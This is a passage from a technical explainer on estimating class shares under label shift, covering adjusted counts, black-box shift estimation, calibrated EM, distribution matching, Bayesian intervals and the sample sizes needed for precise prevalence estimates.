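A team that prefers hard labels can choose the threshold to suit the correction. The threshold for the raw count was meant to make misses and false alarms cancel, but the adjusted count divides by J, so the natural aim is a large J. The method that Tasche analyses, proposed by Forman and later by Friedman, picks the threshold with the largest J. In theory, this means flagging an item when its probability of being code exceeds the share of code in the reference set. If 10% of the reference messages are code, the best threshold is 0.1 rather than the usual 0.5. Tasche reports that this method performs relatively well on many real datasets. *Unified Framework for Quantification* (2016) describes another approach, "Median Sweep", which computes an adjusted count at every threshold and takes the median.

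### Shares below zero

The equation c = Aπ is exact only for the true values of c and A, so solving it with estimates from a real sample can give impossible shares, such as negative ones. Suppose the team samples 100 documents, all academic papers. On average, the classifier would label 20 as web, 10 as code and 70 as academic, but this time it labels 18, 12 and 70. Solving the equations gives −2.5% web, 2.7% code and 99.8% academic.

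These shares add up to 100%, as they always do when the label frequencies for each component add up to 1, but one of them is negative. The easiest remedy is to set negative shares to zero and rescale the rest, which gives 0%, 2.6% and 97.4%. The alternative is constrained least squares, which finds the non-negative shares adding up to 1 whose predicted counts Aπ have the smallest sum of squared differences from the actual counts c. This gives 0%, 1.9% and 98.1%. The two answers are close because the sample counts differed only slightly from their expected values.

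Constrained least squares also works when the matrix has no inverse, although there may be more than one best answer. According to *Unified Framework for Quantification*, Friedman used it for problems with many components, as did Hopkins and King. Bunse (2022), in *On Multi-Class Extensions of Adjusted Classify and Count*, compared four ways to extend the adjusted count beyond two components and added a fifth, which runs the least-squares fit through a soft-max layer, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Damke and Hüllermeier use constrained optimisation as their default, based on Bunse's results.

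Setting negative shares to zero makes a single estimate more sensible but the average of a series less accurate. Suppose a component is absent for four weeks and its adjusted counts are 1%, −1%, 2% and −2%. Their average is 0%, which is correct. With the negatives set to zero, the average is 0.75%. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) updates a model continuously from small batches of unlabelled data and lets the estimated shares go negative for this reason. A team that publishes weekly figures but also tracks a yearly average could store the raw estimates and set negatives to zero only in the published figures.

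### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues call their version of this correction black-box shift estimation. "Black box" means that the method uses only the classifier's outputs. It makes three assumptions:

- Label shift holds.
- Every component in the test data also appears in the reference set.
- The classifier's expected confusion matrix is invertible, so that different sets of true shares always produce different counts.

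The method estimates the ratio w_k = π_k / r_k instead of the test share π_k, where r_k is the share of component k in the reference set. If half the reference messages are code and the test share is 5%, then w is 0.1 for code and 1.9 for everything else. Multiplying each ratio by r_k gives the test share. Lipton and colleagues wanted the ratios because they can serve as weights for retraining the classifier on the new mix.

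The team splits its labelled data into two halves and trains the classifier on one. It runs the classifier on the other half and records how often each pair of true component and assigned label occurs. It then runs the classifier on the unlabelled data, counts the labels and solves the linear system for the weights w. Finally, it sets any negative weights to zero and retrains the classifier with the weights. If the matrix is too close to having no inverse, it leaves all the weights at 1, which assumes that nothing has changed.

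Even a badly biased classifier is good enough, because under label shift its error rates stay the same on the test data. Suppose the running detector's labels are swapped, so that it flags 20% of code messages and 90% of the others. If the true share of code messages is 5%, it flags 86.5% of all messages, but the adjusted count is still (0.865 − 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.9) = 5%.

Accuracy does affect how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. With m labelled items, n unlabelled items and K components, Lipton and colleagues prove that with high probability:

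‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (B / σ²) · (‖w‖² · log m / m + K · log n / n)

The left-hand side is the sum of squared errors in the ratios, and B is a fixed constant. The number σ, the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint frequencies, is zero when the matrix has no inverse. The bound applies once m exceeds 80 log m / σ². More labelled data shrink one term and more unlabelled data shrink the other, so a million unlabelled messages cannot make up for a small reference set. The factor ‖w‖² loosens the bound when the mix has changed a lot. Lipton and colleagues conclude that a team that doesn't know what mix to expect should collect the same number of reference items from each component.

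With such a balanced reference set, the web, code and academic classifier has a σ of about 0.21, compared with 0.33 for a perfect classifier, so the bound on its squared error is about 2.6 times as large. Lipton and colleagues suggest comparing classifiers by σ instead of accuracy, since the team can compute σ from labelled data alone.

Their 2018 experiments used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They changed the class shares artificially and compared black-box shift estimation with kernel mean matching, which looks for weights that make the reference images as a whole resemble the test images. On MNIST, the error of black-box shift estimation fell faster than that of kernel mean matching as the data grew, and kernel mean matching could not handle more than about 8,000 images. They could not run it on CIFAR-10,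 where they compared the reweighted classifier only with an uncorrected one. Because these tests satisfied label shift by construction, they show that the estimator works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real data meet those assumptions.

Under the three assumptions, the counted shares differ between the two sets exactly when the true shares do. A team that only wants to know whether the mix has changed can therefore skip the correction and use a standard statistical test to compare the raw counts. When Lipton and colleagues removed some of the images of the digit 5 from the reference set, a test on the classifier's outputs detected the change more often than a leading test on the images themselves.

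### Why inversion amplifies errors

The adjusted count divides any error in the raw count c by J. With J = 0.7, an error of 1 percentage point in c becomes 1.4 points in π̂, and with J = 0.1 it becomes 10 points. Errors in the measured rates also matter, especially for rare components. If the team had measured the detector's FPR as 9% instead of 10%, the adjusted estimate from a count of 13.5% would be 6.3%, and if they had measured it as 12%, the estimate would be 2.2%.

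The danger grows with the number of components, because each column of the matrix needs its own labelled items. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, point out that the estimated matrix can happen to lie arbitrarily close to one without an inverse, in which case the estimated ratios can be arbitrarily bad. Their remedy is regularisation, which means adding a penalty for extreme answers. They write the amount of shift as θ = w − 1, which is zero when nothing has changed, and choose the θ that minimises

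‖Âθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖

Here Â is the estimated matrix of joint frequencies, b̂ is the difference between the test counts and the reference counts, and Δ reflects the likely error in Â. The penalty pulls the estimate towards "no shift". They then set w = 1 + λθ, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much data there is. Their error bound is about K times smaller than that of Lipton and colleagues, and it doesn't require a minimum number of labelled items.

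The penalty reduces the variance but introduces a bias. In the example with half the reference messages about code, the unpenalised ratio for a 5% test share is 0.1. With λ = 0.5 it becomes 0.55, and the estimated share becomes 27.5%, halfway between the adjusted count and the reference share. Shrinking towards the reference share may be reasonable if the reference set comes from last month's traffic, because the mix has probably not changed much. It makes no sense if the team chose the 50% share for convenience, as ours did. Such a team should shrink towards a plausible earlier mix or not at all.

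Azizzadenesheli and colleagues tested λ on MNIST with 1,000 labelled images and a varying number of unlabelled ones. With very few unlabelled images, the classifier trained without weights was the most accurate. With 10 to 500, a λ between 0 and 1 was best, and with more than 1,000, the full correction was best. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the regularised ratios had smaller errors than those of Lipton and colleagues, especially under large shifts, but in some cases a classifier trained without weights beat both methods. Much of this evidence concerns the accuracy of the retrained classifier, and a method that improves accuracy may still give biased shares.

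### Borrowing information from similar labels

With a hundred components, many will have too few labelled items for a good estimate of their errors. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, shares information between labels with similar meanings, so that data on buses also help with cars. The method links each label to its nearest neighbours in a graph. For CIFAR, the graph is built from a model's numerical representations of the class names. A Bayesian model then favours solutions in which linked labels have similar shares and patterns of confusion. It also returns a range of plausible values for each share.

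Kimura compared the method with four others on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, using 5,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled images. The figures are the sums of absolute differences between true and estimated shares, so half of each is the shortfall in overlap accuracy:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift estimation | 0.038 | 0.112 | 1.62 |
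| Saerens and colleagues' method | 0.052 | 0.194 | 2.10 |
| Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' regularised version | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.92 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| Graph-smoothed version | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the overlap accuracy rises from 94.4% for the plain method to 98.8% for the graph-smoothed one. The CIFAR-100 column is harder to trust because its figure of 2.10 for the method of Saerens and colleagues cannot be correct as labelled. That method always returns valid shares, and the sum of absolute differences between two sets of valid shares cannot exceed 2. The column may still rank the methods correctly.

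Graph smoothing introduces its own bias, because similar topics need not be equally common. Questions about Python and Fortran are close in meaning, but Python questions are far more common. Kimura proves that the bias from a wrong graph shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the total number of items N grows. In the CIFAR tests, each class's true share depended only on its position in the list, not on its similarity to other classes, which suggests that the method tolerates some mismatch between the graph and the true shares.

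### Ruling out impossible shares instead of inverting

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, start with a confidence interval for every entry of the matrix and every count. They then keep all non-negative ratios compatible with these intervals, which avoids inverting the matrix.

The running detector shows how this differs from inversion. Suppose the team knows only that TPR lies between 75% and 85%, FPR between 8% and 12%, and the counted share between 13% and 14%. A share π is possible if the largest count it could produce is at least 13% and the smallest is at most 14%:

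0.85π + 0.12(1 − π) ≥ 0.13 and 0.75π + 0.08(1 − π) ≤ 0.14

The true share is therefore between 1.4% and 9.0%. Calculating the numerator and denominator of the adjusted count separately from the same intervals gives 1.3% to 9.5%. This range is wider because its upper end uses an FPR of 8% in the numerator and 12% in the denominator, although the detector has only one FPR.

The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of components. Li and colleagues prove that their intervals are never wider than those from an earlier method that performs the elimination on intervals. On synthetic data with 200 or more classes, the earlier method's intervals were typically about 1,900 times as wide. Li and colleagues' method took 1.7 seconds for 500 classes.

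The guarantee requires label shift to hold exactly. Li and colleagues also tried street images from Singapore as reference data and from Boston as test data, where label shift probably does not hold. They used the ratios to build sets of candidate labels that should contain the right label at least 90% of the time. Even sets built with the true ratios contained it less often than that. Sets built with the new method reached 90%, but only because its intervals were wide enough to make up for part of the mismatch, and this margin shrinks as the samples grow.

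## Estimating shares from the classifier's probabilities

The adjusted count starts from a count of labels or an average of probabilities, and both leave out part of what the outputs reveal about the mix. Suppose a new detector gives each message one of four outputs, and the reference set holds equal numbers of messages from component A and component B:

| Output | Share of A's messages | Share of B's messages | Probability of A in the reference set | Share of test messages |
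|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 5% | 0.91 | 16.25% |
| High | 30% | 15% | 0.67 | 18.75% |
| Low | 15% | 30% | 0.33 | 26.25% |
| Very low | 5% | 50% | 0.09 | 38.75% |

The last column is calculated from a true test share of 25% for A. For example, the "very high" entry is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5%.

If the team labels the two upper rows as A, it catches 80% of A's messages and wrongly flags 20% of B's. It flags 35% of the test messages, so the adjusted count is (0.35 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 25%. This is correct, but the labels discard the difference between an output of 0.91 and one of 0.67. With 1,000 test messages and exactly known error rates, the adjusted count has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. An estimate that uses all four rows can reduce this to 2.25 points, and the team would need about 25% more messages to get the same precision from labels.

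### Choosing the shares that make the outputs most probable

The maximum-likelihood method tries out possible shares and keeps those under which the observed outputs are most probable. For a candidate mix, the probability of drawing message x is Σ_k π_k p_k(x). The team does not know p_k(x), but it can get what it needs from the classifier. Let g_k(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to component k, and r_k the share of k in the reference set. By Bayes' rule, p_k(x) is proportional to g_k(x) / r_k, with the same factor for every component. The best shares are therefore those that maximise

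Σ_i log Σ_k π_k g_k(x_i) / r_k

where i runs over the n test messages. Dividing by r_k removes the influence of the reference mix.

Saerens and colleagues find the maximum with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general algorithm for problems with missing data, which here are the labels:

1. Set the current shares π_k to the reference shares r_k.
2. For each test message, multiply the classifier's probability for each component by π_k / r_k, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
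3. Average these new probabilities over all test messages. The averages are the new shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

Merging the four outputs above into two, "high" and "low", makes the arithmetic easier to follow. An output is high for 80% of A and 20% of B, and the reference shares are equal, so the probability of A is 0.8 for a high output and 0.2 for a low one. In the test data, 35% of outputs are high.

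| Round | Current share of A | Probability of A if high | Probability of A if low | New share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.257 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.255 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

In round 1 the new share is 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.41, the plain average of the classifier's probabilities. This is too high because those probabilities assume that half of all messages are A. Since 0.41 is below 0.5, A must be rarer than in the reference set, so round 2 lowers the probability of A for every message, and the average falls again. Each round removes roughly a third of the remaining error.

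The limit equals the adjusted count, (0.35 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.25. With only two possible outputs, the observed data are most probable when the predicted share of high outputs equals the observed share, which is the equation the adjusted count solves. The two methods differ when no share between 0 and 1 solves that equation. If only 15% of outputs were high, the adjusted count would be −8%, while EM's estimate would approach zero but never go below it.

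The last round also gives corrected probabilities for individual messages. In the test data, a message with a high output has a 57% chance of being A, not 80%.

Saerens and colleagues also describe a test of whether the shares have changed. The test statistic is twice the log-likelihood at the new shares minus the log-likelihood at the reference shares, with the doubling applied to the whole difference. If the shares haven't changed, it follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, the statistic is 9.1 for 100 messages, above the 1% threshold of 6.6, so 100 messages are enough to show that the shares have changed. With 50 messages it is 4.6, below the threshold.

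On artificial data with a reference share of 50%, Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix correction. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the matrix correction 18.1%. At 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, EM was closer for diabetes (24.8% against 31.3%) and breast cancer (18.0% against 26.2%), while the matrix correction was closer for liver disorders (21.5% against 24.6%). The comparison probably understates the accuracy of the matrix correction, because they measured the confusion matrix on the network's own training data. A network usually makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data, and error rates that are too low make the correction too small.

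### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

EM assumes the classifier's probabilities are correct, whereas the adjusted count needs only the measured error rates. Suppose the detector in the example is overconfident and outputs 0.95 and 0.05 where 0.8 and 0.2 would be right. EM then converges to the share π that solves 0.05 + 0.90π = 0.35, which is 33% instead of 25%.

The error depends on how far the mix has moved:

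| True share of A | High outputs | EM with correct probabilities (0.8 and 0.2) | EM with overconfident ones (0.95 and 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 35% | 25% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 5% | 20% |

The overconfident detector gives the right answer when there is no shift, so a check on data with the reference mix would not reveal the problem. When the true share is 5%, its estimate is four times that. If the outputs are exactly 1 and 0, re-weighting changes nothing and EM returns the raw count. An underconfident detector causes the opposite error. With outputs of 0.7 and 0.3, it would estimate a true share of 25% as 12.5%.

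Neural networks are often overconfident. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, therefore correct the outputs on labelled data held out from training before they run EM. The usual correction is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score z_k for each component and turns the scores into probabilities, and temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T. A T above 1 makes all the outputs less confident. Alexandari and colleagues found that this often leaves a systematic bias, in which the average probability for a class differs from the class's actual share. Their bias-corrected version adds a constant b_k for each component:

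probability of k = exp(z_k / T + b_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T + b_j)

They tested it on image datasets, with large and small random changes in the class shares. The figures below are median squared errors in the ratios w_k = π_k / r_k, with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 of each for CIFAR-100:

| Method | CIFAR-10, large shift | CIFAR-100, large shift | CIFAR-100, small shift |
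|---|---|---|---|
| EM, no calibration | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 0.36 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| EM, bias-corrected | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.088 |
| Soft matrix inversion, no calibration | 0.0009 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Regularised soft matrix, no calibration | 0.0009 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Regularised soft matrix, bias-corrected | 0.0009 | 0.24 | 0.073 |

For CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the reference set, calibration cuts EM's typical error in a share from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.15. Without it, EM is clearly worse than inverting the matrix. For a small shift among a hundred classes, the regularised matrix has the smallest error instead, probably because its penalty pulls the estimate towards "no shift". For a large shift, even the best estimate in the CIFAR-100 column is off by about a third of an average class's share.

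The usual measure of calibration is a poor guide to choosing a correction for estimating shares, because it checks only the probability of the most likely label. Earlier researchers found that a method with class-specific constants did slightly worse on this measure than temperature scaling, but Alexandari and colleagues got some of their best share estimates with that method.

They also show that the function EM maximises is concave, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower peak, a possibility that Saerens and colleagues had left open. They add that the reference shares r_k should be the averages of the calibrated outputs on the held-out data, not the fractions of labels. Only the averages make EM return the old shares when nothing has changed, and using them protects the estimate when some bias remains.

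Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose a newer method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. They first count the labels of the messages on which the classifier is most confident. They then go through the rest from most to least confident, re-weight each message's probabilities by the shares counted so far, and add its most likely label to the count. The probabilities only have to be accurate enough to make the right label the most likely one. They report smaller errors than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at different levels of calibration and shift.

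Classifiers are very accurate on those datasets, and the method depends on that accuracy. In the example with high and low outputs, the most likely label stays A for every high output and B for every low one, so the method would return the raw 35%. For a detector that often confuses two topics, calibrated EM is safer.

### The confusion matrix as a coarse calibration

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) show in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that EM and matrix inversion both replace each message with a summary, then look for the mix of reference components that reproduces the distribution of summaries in the test data. Matrix inversion summarises each message as a single label, while EM keeps more detail by using the whole list of calibrated probabilities.

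A team can also use a confusion matrix to calibrate a classifier. If 80% of the reference messages labelled A really belong to A, the team can give every message with that label a probability of 0.8. These probabilities are calibrated, but a borderline message gets the same one as an obvious message. Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood on such probabilities and got about the same errors as matrix inversion on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. With finer probabilities, maximum likelihood had squared errors 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the shift. EM's advantage therefore comes from the information in the probabilities, not from the way it fits them. In another test on artificial data, Garg and colleagues grouped the probabilities into bins, and the error fell as the number of bins grew.

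They also prove that, given enough data, EM finds the true shares if two conditions hold. First, the outputs must be calibrated as a whole, meaning that among messages with the same list of probabilities, the components occur in those proportions. Calibrating each component's probability separately is not enough. Second, the soft confusion matrix must be invertible, as matrix inversion also requires. EM therefore cannot separate two components that the classifier treats alike.

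Their bound on the error has two parts. The first comes from the limited number of test messages, n, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The second comes from miscalibration and does not depend on n. It falls at a rate of 1/√m, where m is the number of labelled examples, towards whatever error the calibration method cannot remove.

### Matching the whole distribution of scores

A team can use the detail in the scores whether or not they are calibrated probabilities, because the reference set shows how each component's scores are distributed. In the table of four outputs, the second and third columns are the score histograms of A and B, and the last column is the histogram of the test data. The team tries each possible share π of A and keeps the one for which π times A's histogram plus (1 − π) times B's is closest to the test histogram. A share of 25% reproduces all four test figures. At 35%,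 the mixture would have 20.75% very high outputs instead of 16.25%.

These methods differ mainly in how they measure closeness. HDy uses the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and Forman's mixture model compares cumulative distributions. Others use no classifier. HDx matches the histogram of each input feature, and Hopkins and King's method, called "readme" in their software, matches combinations of a few randomly chosen features and averages the results over many such choices.

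With many components, a separate histogram for each one loses information. One message may have probabilities of 0.5 for code, 0.4 for academic papers and 0.1 for web pages, and another 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both fall into the same bin for code, although their other probabilities differ. *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (2024) replaces the histograms with one density per component, defined over the whole list of probabilities. It places a small smooth bump at each reference item's probabilities and adds up the bumps for each component. The estimated shares are those that make the test outputs most probable under the mixture of these densities.

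### Which methods do best in practice

The largest comparison is by Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They ran 24 methods on 40 datasets, more than 5 million runs in all, varying the shares in the training and test data and the amount of training data. Their main error measure is the sum of absolute differences, so overlap accuracy is one minus half of it. These are averages over datasets for some of the methods:

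| Method | Two components | Three to five components |
|---|---|---|
| Median sweep (adjusted counts at many thresholds) | 96% | 78% |
| HDy (score histograms) | 95% | 79% |
| Soft confusion matrix, constrained | 95% | 86% |
| HDx (feature histograms) | 94% | 88% |
| EM | 93% | 86% |
| Adjusted count at the usual threshold | 84% | 65% |
| Raw count | 74% | 65% |

No method was best in every case. With two components, the best methods were the median sweep, the adjusted count at the threshold with the largest J, Friedman's method, Forman's mixture model, and HDy with its relatives. The plain adjusted count did much worse than the median sweep, which leaves out thresholds where J is below 0.25. Some training sets contained only 5% of one component, and a classifier trained on such data rarely assigns the rare label at the usual threshold. J is then small, and dividing by it magnifies every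 error.

With three to five components, the errors were several times larger and the ranking of the methods changed. HDx did best, followed by methods that also estimate all the shares together, including EM and the soft confusion matrix. The median sweep and HDy handle only two components, so Schumacher and colleagues applied them to each component against all the others and rescaled the results. This works badly because the "others" are a mixture whose make-up changes, as in the earlier example where separate corrections added up to 107%.

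Schumacher and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate classifier gives better estimates of the shares. They tuned four kinds of classifier for accuracy on the 24 smaller datasets. With two components, tuning hardly helped, and the best methods got slightly worse. With more components, it helped on average but not on every dataset. EM with a tuned logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs probabilities, did best in that case, but this result comes from only nine datasets.

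They then tested the methods on Amazon product reviews from a 2022 research competition, where the task was to estimate the shares of 28 product categories in samples of 1,000 reviews. EM and the soft confusion matrix did best, while HDx, which needs its features cut into bins, did poorly. The competition also supplied validation samples with known shares. When Schumacher and colleagues used these to choose the settings that gave the most accurate shares, instead of the most accurate labels, most methods improved a great deal. EM rose from mediocre to best on the two-component task and was also best with 28 categories. They recommend tuning the classifier this way, as part of the method that estimates the shares.

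The sampling in all these experiments satisfies label shift by design, so the ranking gives little evidence about which method works best when the components themselves change.

*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) refines the density method, whose smooth bumps extend to impossible outputs such as negative probabilities. The new version avoids this by working with logarithms of ratios between probabilities. These logarithms grow without limit as a probability nears zero, so the method first moves every output slightly towards equal probabilities. The paper compared six methods on 42 datasets of text, tables and images, with 2 to 100 classes. Without the adjustment towards equal probabilities, the new version failed badly on several datasets.

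The new version had an average rank of 1.9, where 1 is best, compared with 2.2 for the older density method, 2.5 for EM, 4.1 for the adjusted count, 4.6 for the raw count and 5.7 for the plain average of probabilities. Its lead over EM is statistically significant, but its lead over the older density method is not. EM with calibrated probabilities is still a strong choice and is much simpler to run.

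### Estimates with a range

All of these methods return a single set of shares. A Bayesian method returns a probability for every possible set, from which the team can read a range. It starts from a prior, which is how plausible each set was before the team saw the data, and updates it with the observed counts.

Suppose that 35 of 100 outputs are high, the error rates are still 80% and 20%, and all shares of A are equally plausible beforehand. The share of A then lies between about 11% and 41% with 95% probability. If only 15 outputs were high, the adjusted count would be −8%, while the Bayesian method would put the share below about 10% with 95% probability. That upper bound is more useful to a team reporting the share of a rare topic than a negative number or a bare zero.

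*Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) applies this to the confusion matrix and treats its entries as uncertain too, so a small reference set widens the range. The calculation needs only the table of labelled counts and the counts of test labels, so once the classifier has labelled the messages, it takes no longer for a million than for a thousand. Because the method does not invert the matrix, it still gives a range when the classifier cannot tell two components apart. The range for each of their shares stays wide, but the range for their sum may still be narrow.

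In simulations with five components, 1,000 labelled items and 500 unlabelled items, the method's best single estimate was about as accurate as matrix inversion. It was more accurate than matrix inversion when the classifier had fewer labels than there were components, because it could still learn the shares of the components that the classifier separated. The simulations did not test how often the ranges contained the true shares.

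*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) judges methods by the width of their 90% ranges as well as by how often the ranges contain the true share. Its own method is a Bayesian version of score-histogram matching for two components.

Moreo and colleagues made the same kind of check with more components. Their ranges should contain 95% of the true shares, and the table gives the average distance from that target in percentage points. The last column shows the distance after they adjusted the width of the ranges on validation samples with known shares:

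| Method | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count, resampled | 39.3 | not tested |
| Bayesian confusion matrix | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| Bayesian EM | 10.9 | 6.0 |
| Bayesian density method, new version | 7.9 | 3.3 |

The raw count with resampling repeats the count on many random redraws of the data and reports how much it varies. Its ranges reflect sampling noise but not the bias of the count, so they are narrow and miss the true share far more often than the intended 5% of the time. The Bayesian confusion matrix is the most reliable without adjustment, but its ranges are wider and its single estimates are less accurate. The density method treats the reference densities as exact, which may be why its ranges need adjusting. A team without validation samples of known make-up cannot make that adjustment and would get more trustworthy ranges from the Bayesian confusion matrix.

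## How accurate the classifier must be, and how much data can make up for it

The width of these ranges depends on how well the classifier separates the components and on how many labelled and unlabelled items the team has. For the adjusted count, a single formula gives the trade-off between these three factors.

The adjusted count, π̂ = (c − FPR) / J, turns an error of 1 point in c into one of 1/J points. The two measured error rates have sampling errors as well. If the measured false-positive rate is 1 point too high, the estimate is (1 − π)/J points too low. If the measured true-positive rate is 1 point too high, it is π/J points too low. The errors are independent when the reference set and the test data are separate samples, so their variances add up. With m₀ labelled items outside the component and m₁ inside it:

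Var(π̂) ≈ [ c(1 − c)/n + (1 − π)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + π² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / J²

Each part is the usual variance of a measured proportion times the square of that proportion's effect on the estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses this formula for AI judges, and epidemiologists have used it for disease surveys since at least 2014.

Suppose the true share is 5% and the team wants a standard error of 1 point, so that a 95% interval runs from about 3% to 7%. The variance must then be 0.01² = 0.0001. The running detector counts c = 13.5%, so the first part is 0.135 × 0.865 / 0.49 = 0.238, divided by n. It reaches 0.0001 at about 2,400 unlabelled messages. The second part is 0.95² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.49 = 0.166, divided by m₀, which requires about 1,660 labelled messages that are not code. The third part needs only about 8 labelled code messages. Here are the same calculations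 for other detectors, taking each part alone:

| TPR and FPR | J | Unlabelled items | Labelled items outside the component | Labelled items inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 475 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% and 1% | 0.79 | 750 | 140 | 6 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.90 | 1,060 | 530 | 2 |
| 50% and 1% | 0.49 | 1,390 | 370 | 26 |
| 80% and 10% | 0.70 | 2,400 | 1,660 | 8 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 60,000 | 54,000 | 150 |

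A team that used exactly the three sample sizes from one row of the table would have a standard error of √3 ≈ 1.7 points, because all three sources of error would contribute. The formula is unreliable for samples as small as 2 or 8, so in practice the sample size in the last column should be at least a few dozen.

The 475 in the top row applies if the messages are a sample from a larger stream. If the team only wants the share among the messages it has, a perfect classifier gives it exactly. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* computes its intervals for this narrower target.

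Unlabelled data can make up for a poor classifier. The detector with rates of 60% and 40% needs 60,000 unlabelled messages, and the team has a million. Running the detector on them takes little effort, but labelling 54,000 messages by hand would take months.

J is an incomplete guide when a component is rare. The detector with rates of 50% and 1% has a J of only 0.49, yet it needs fewer items in the table's first two columns than the running detector, whose J is 0.70. At a share of 5%, 19 messages in 20 are not code, so most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms. Raising the running detector's TPR to 100% would cut the labelled non-code messages it needs from 1,660 to about 1,000, but lowering its FPR to 1% would cut them to 140. A strict threshold is therefore better for a rare component than the one with the largest J. *Two-stage lot quality assurance sampling framework for monitoring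 and evaluation* reports the same effect of false alarms in surveys of tropical diseases. With a prevalence threshold of 2%, five sampled clusters and a test that catches 80% of cases, the survey needs about 1,300 people per cluster if the test wrongly flags 2% of healthy people, and 400 if it flags 0.1%.

J varies widely among classifiers in use. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two language models graded answers to mathematics and biology exam questions, and their J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. The 95% interval for the lowest value ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so that judge may have been no better than chance. 1/J² is about 2 at the highest J and 113 at the lowest.

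### The labelled items set a floor

The team in the first section tested its detector on 1,000 code messages and 1,000 others. With that reference set and a million unlabelled messages, of which 5% are code, the estimated share of code has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.5% to 7.5%. More than 99% of the variance comes from the 1,000 non-code messages, so even a billion unlabelled messages would leave the interval practically unchanged.

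*Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* (Liu, 2026) considers a depression questionnaire with a sensitivity and specificity of 86% each, measured on 28 people with depression and 1,017 without. Liu wanted the 95% interval for prevalence to extend no more than 2 percentage points either side of the estimate. With this reference set, it extends at least 2.9 points either side, however many people the survey reaches. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on the 1,017 people without depression. Liu then compared two plans with almost the same budget, assuming that a validation interview costs five times as much as an invitation to the survey. The plan that kept the original reference set met the target in 0.03% of simulations. The other plan invited 21,708 people and validated the questionnaire on 240 people with depression and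 4,538 without, and it met the target in 53% of simulations.

The team can also lower the standard error by splitting its labels better. With 2,000 labels, the best split for the running detector at a 5% share is about 1,870 outside the component and 130 inside, which lowers the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.97. The best split depends on the unknown share and error rates, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* starts with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, then divides the rest using the pilot's error rates and the raw count. For the running detector, this rule would put about 1,640 labels outside the component and 360 inside, with a standard error of 1.02 points.

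With very few labels, the correction can be useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether the items that other models recommend exist in a given catalogue. For the film dataset MovieLens, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Even a judge that is right on all three items could have a false-positive rate of up to about 63%.

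Between these extremes, the raw count may be the better estimate. At a true share of 20%, the detector in the running example gives a raw count of 24%, an error of 4 points. With 80 labelled items of each kind, the adjusted count also has a standard error of 4 points, so with fewer labels it will typically be further off than the raw count.

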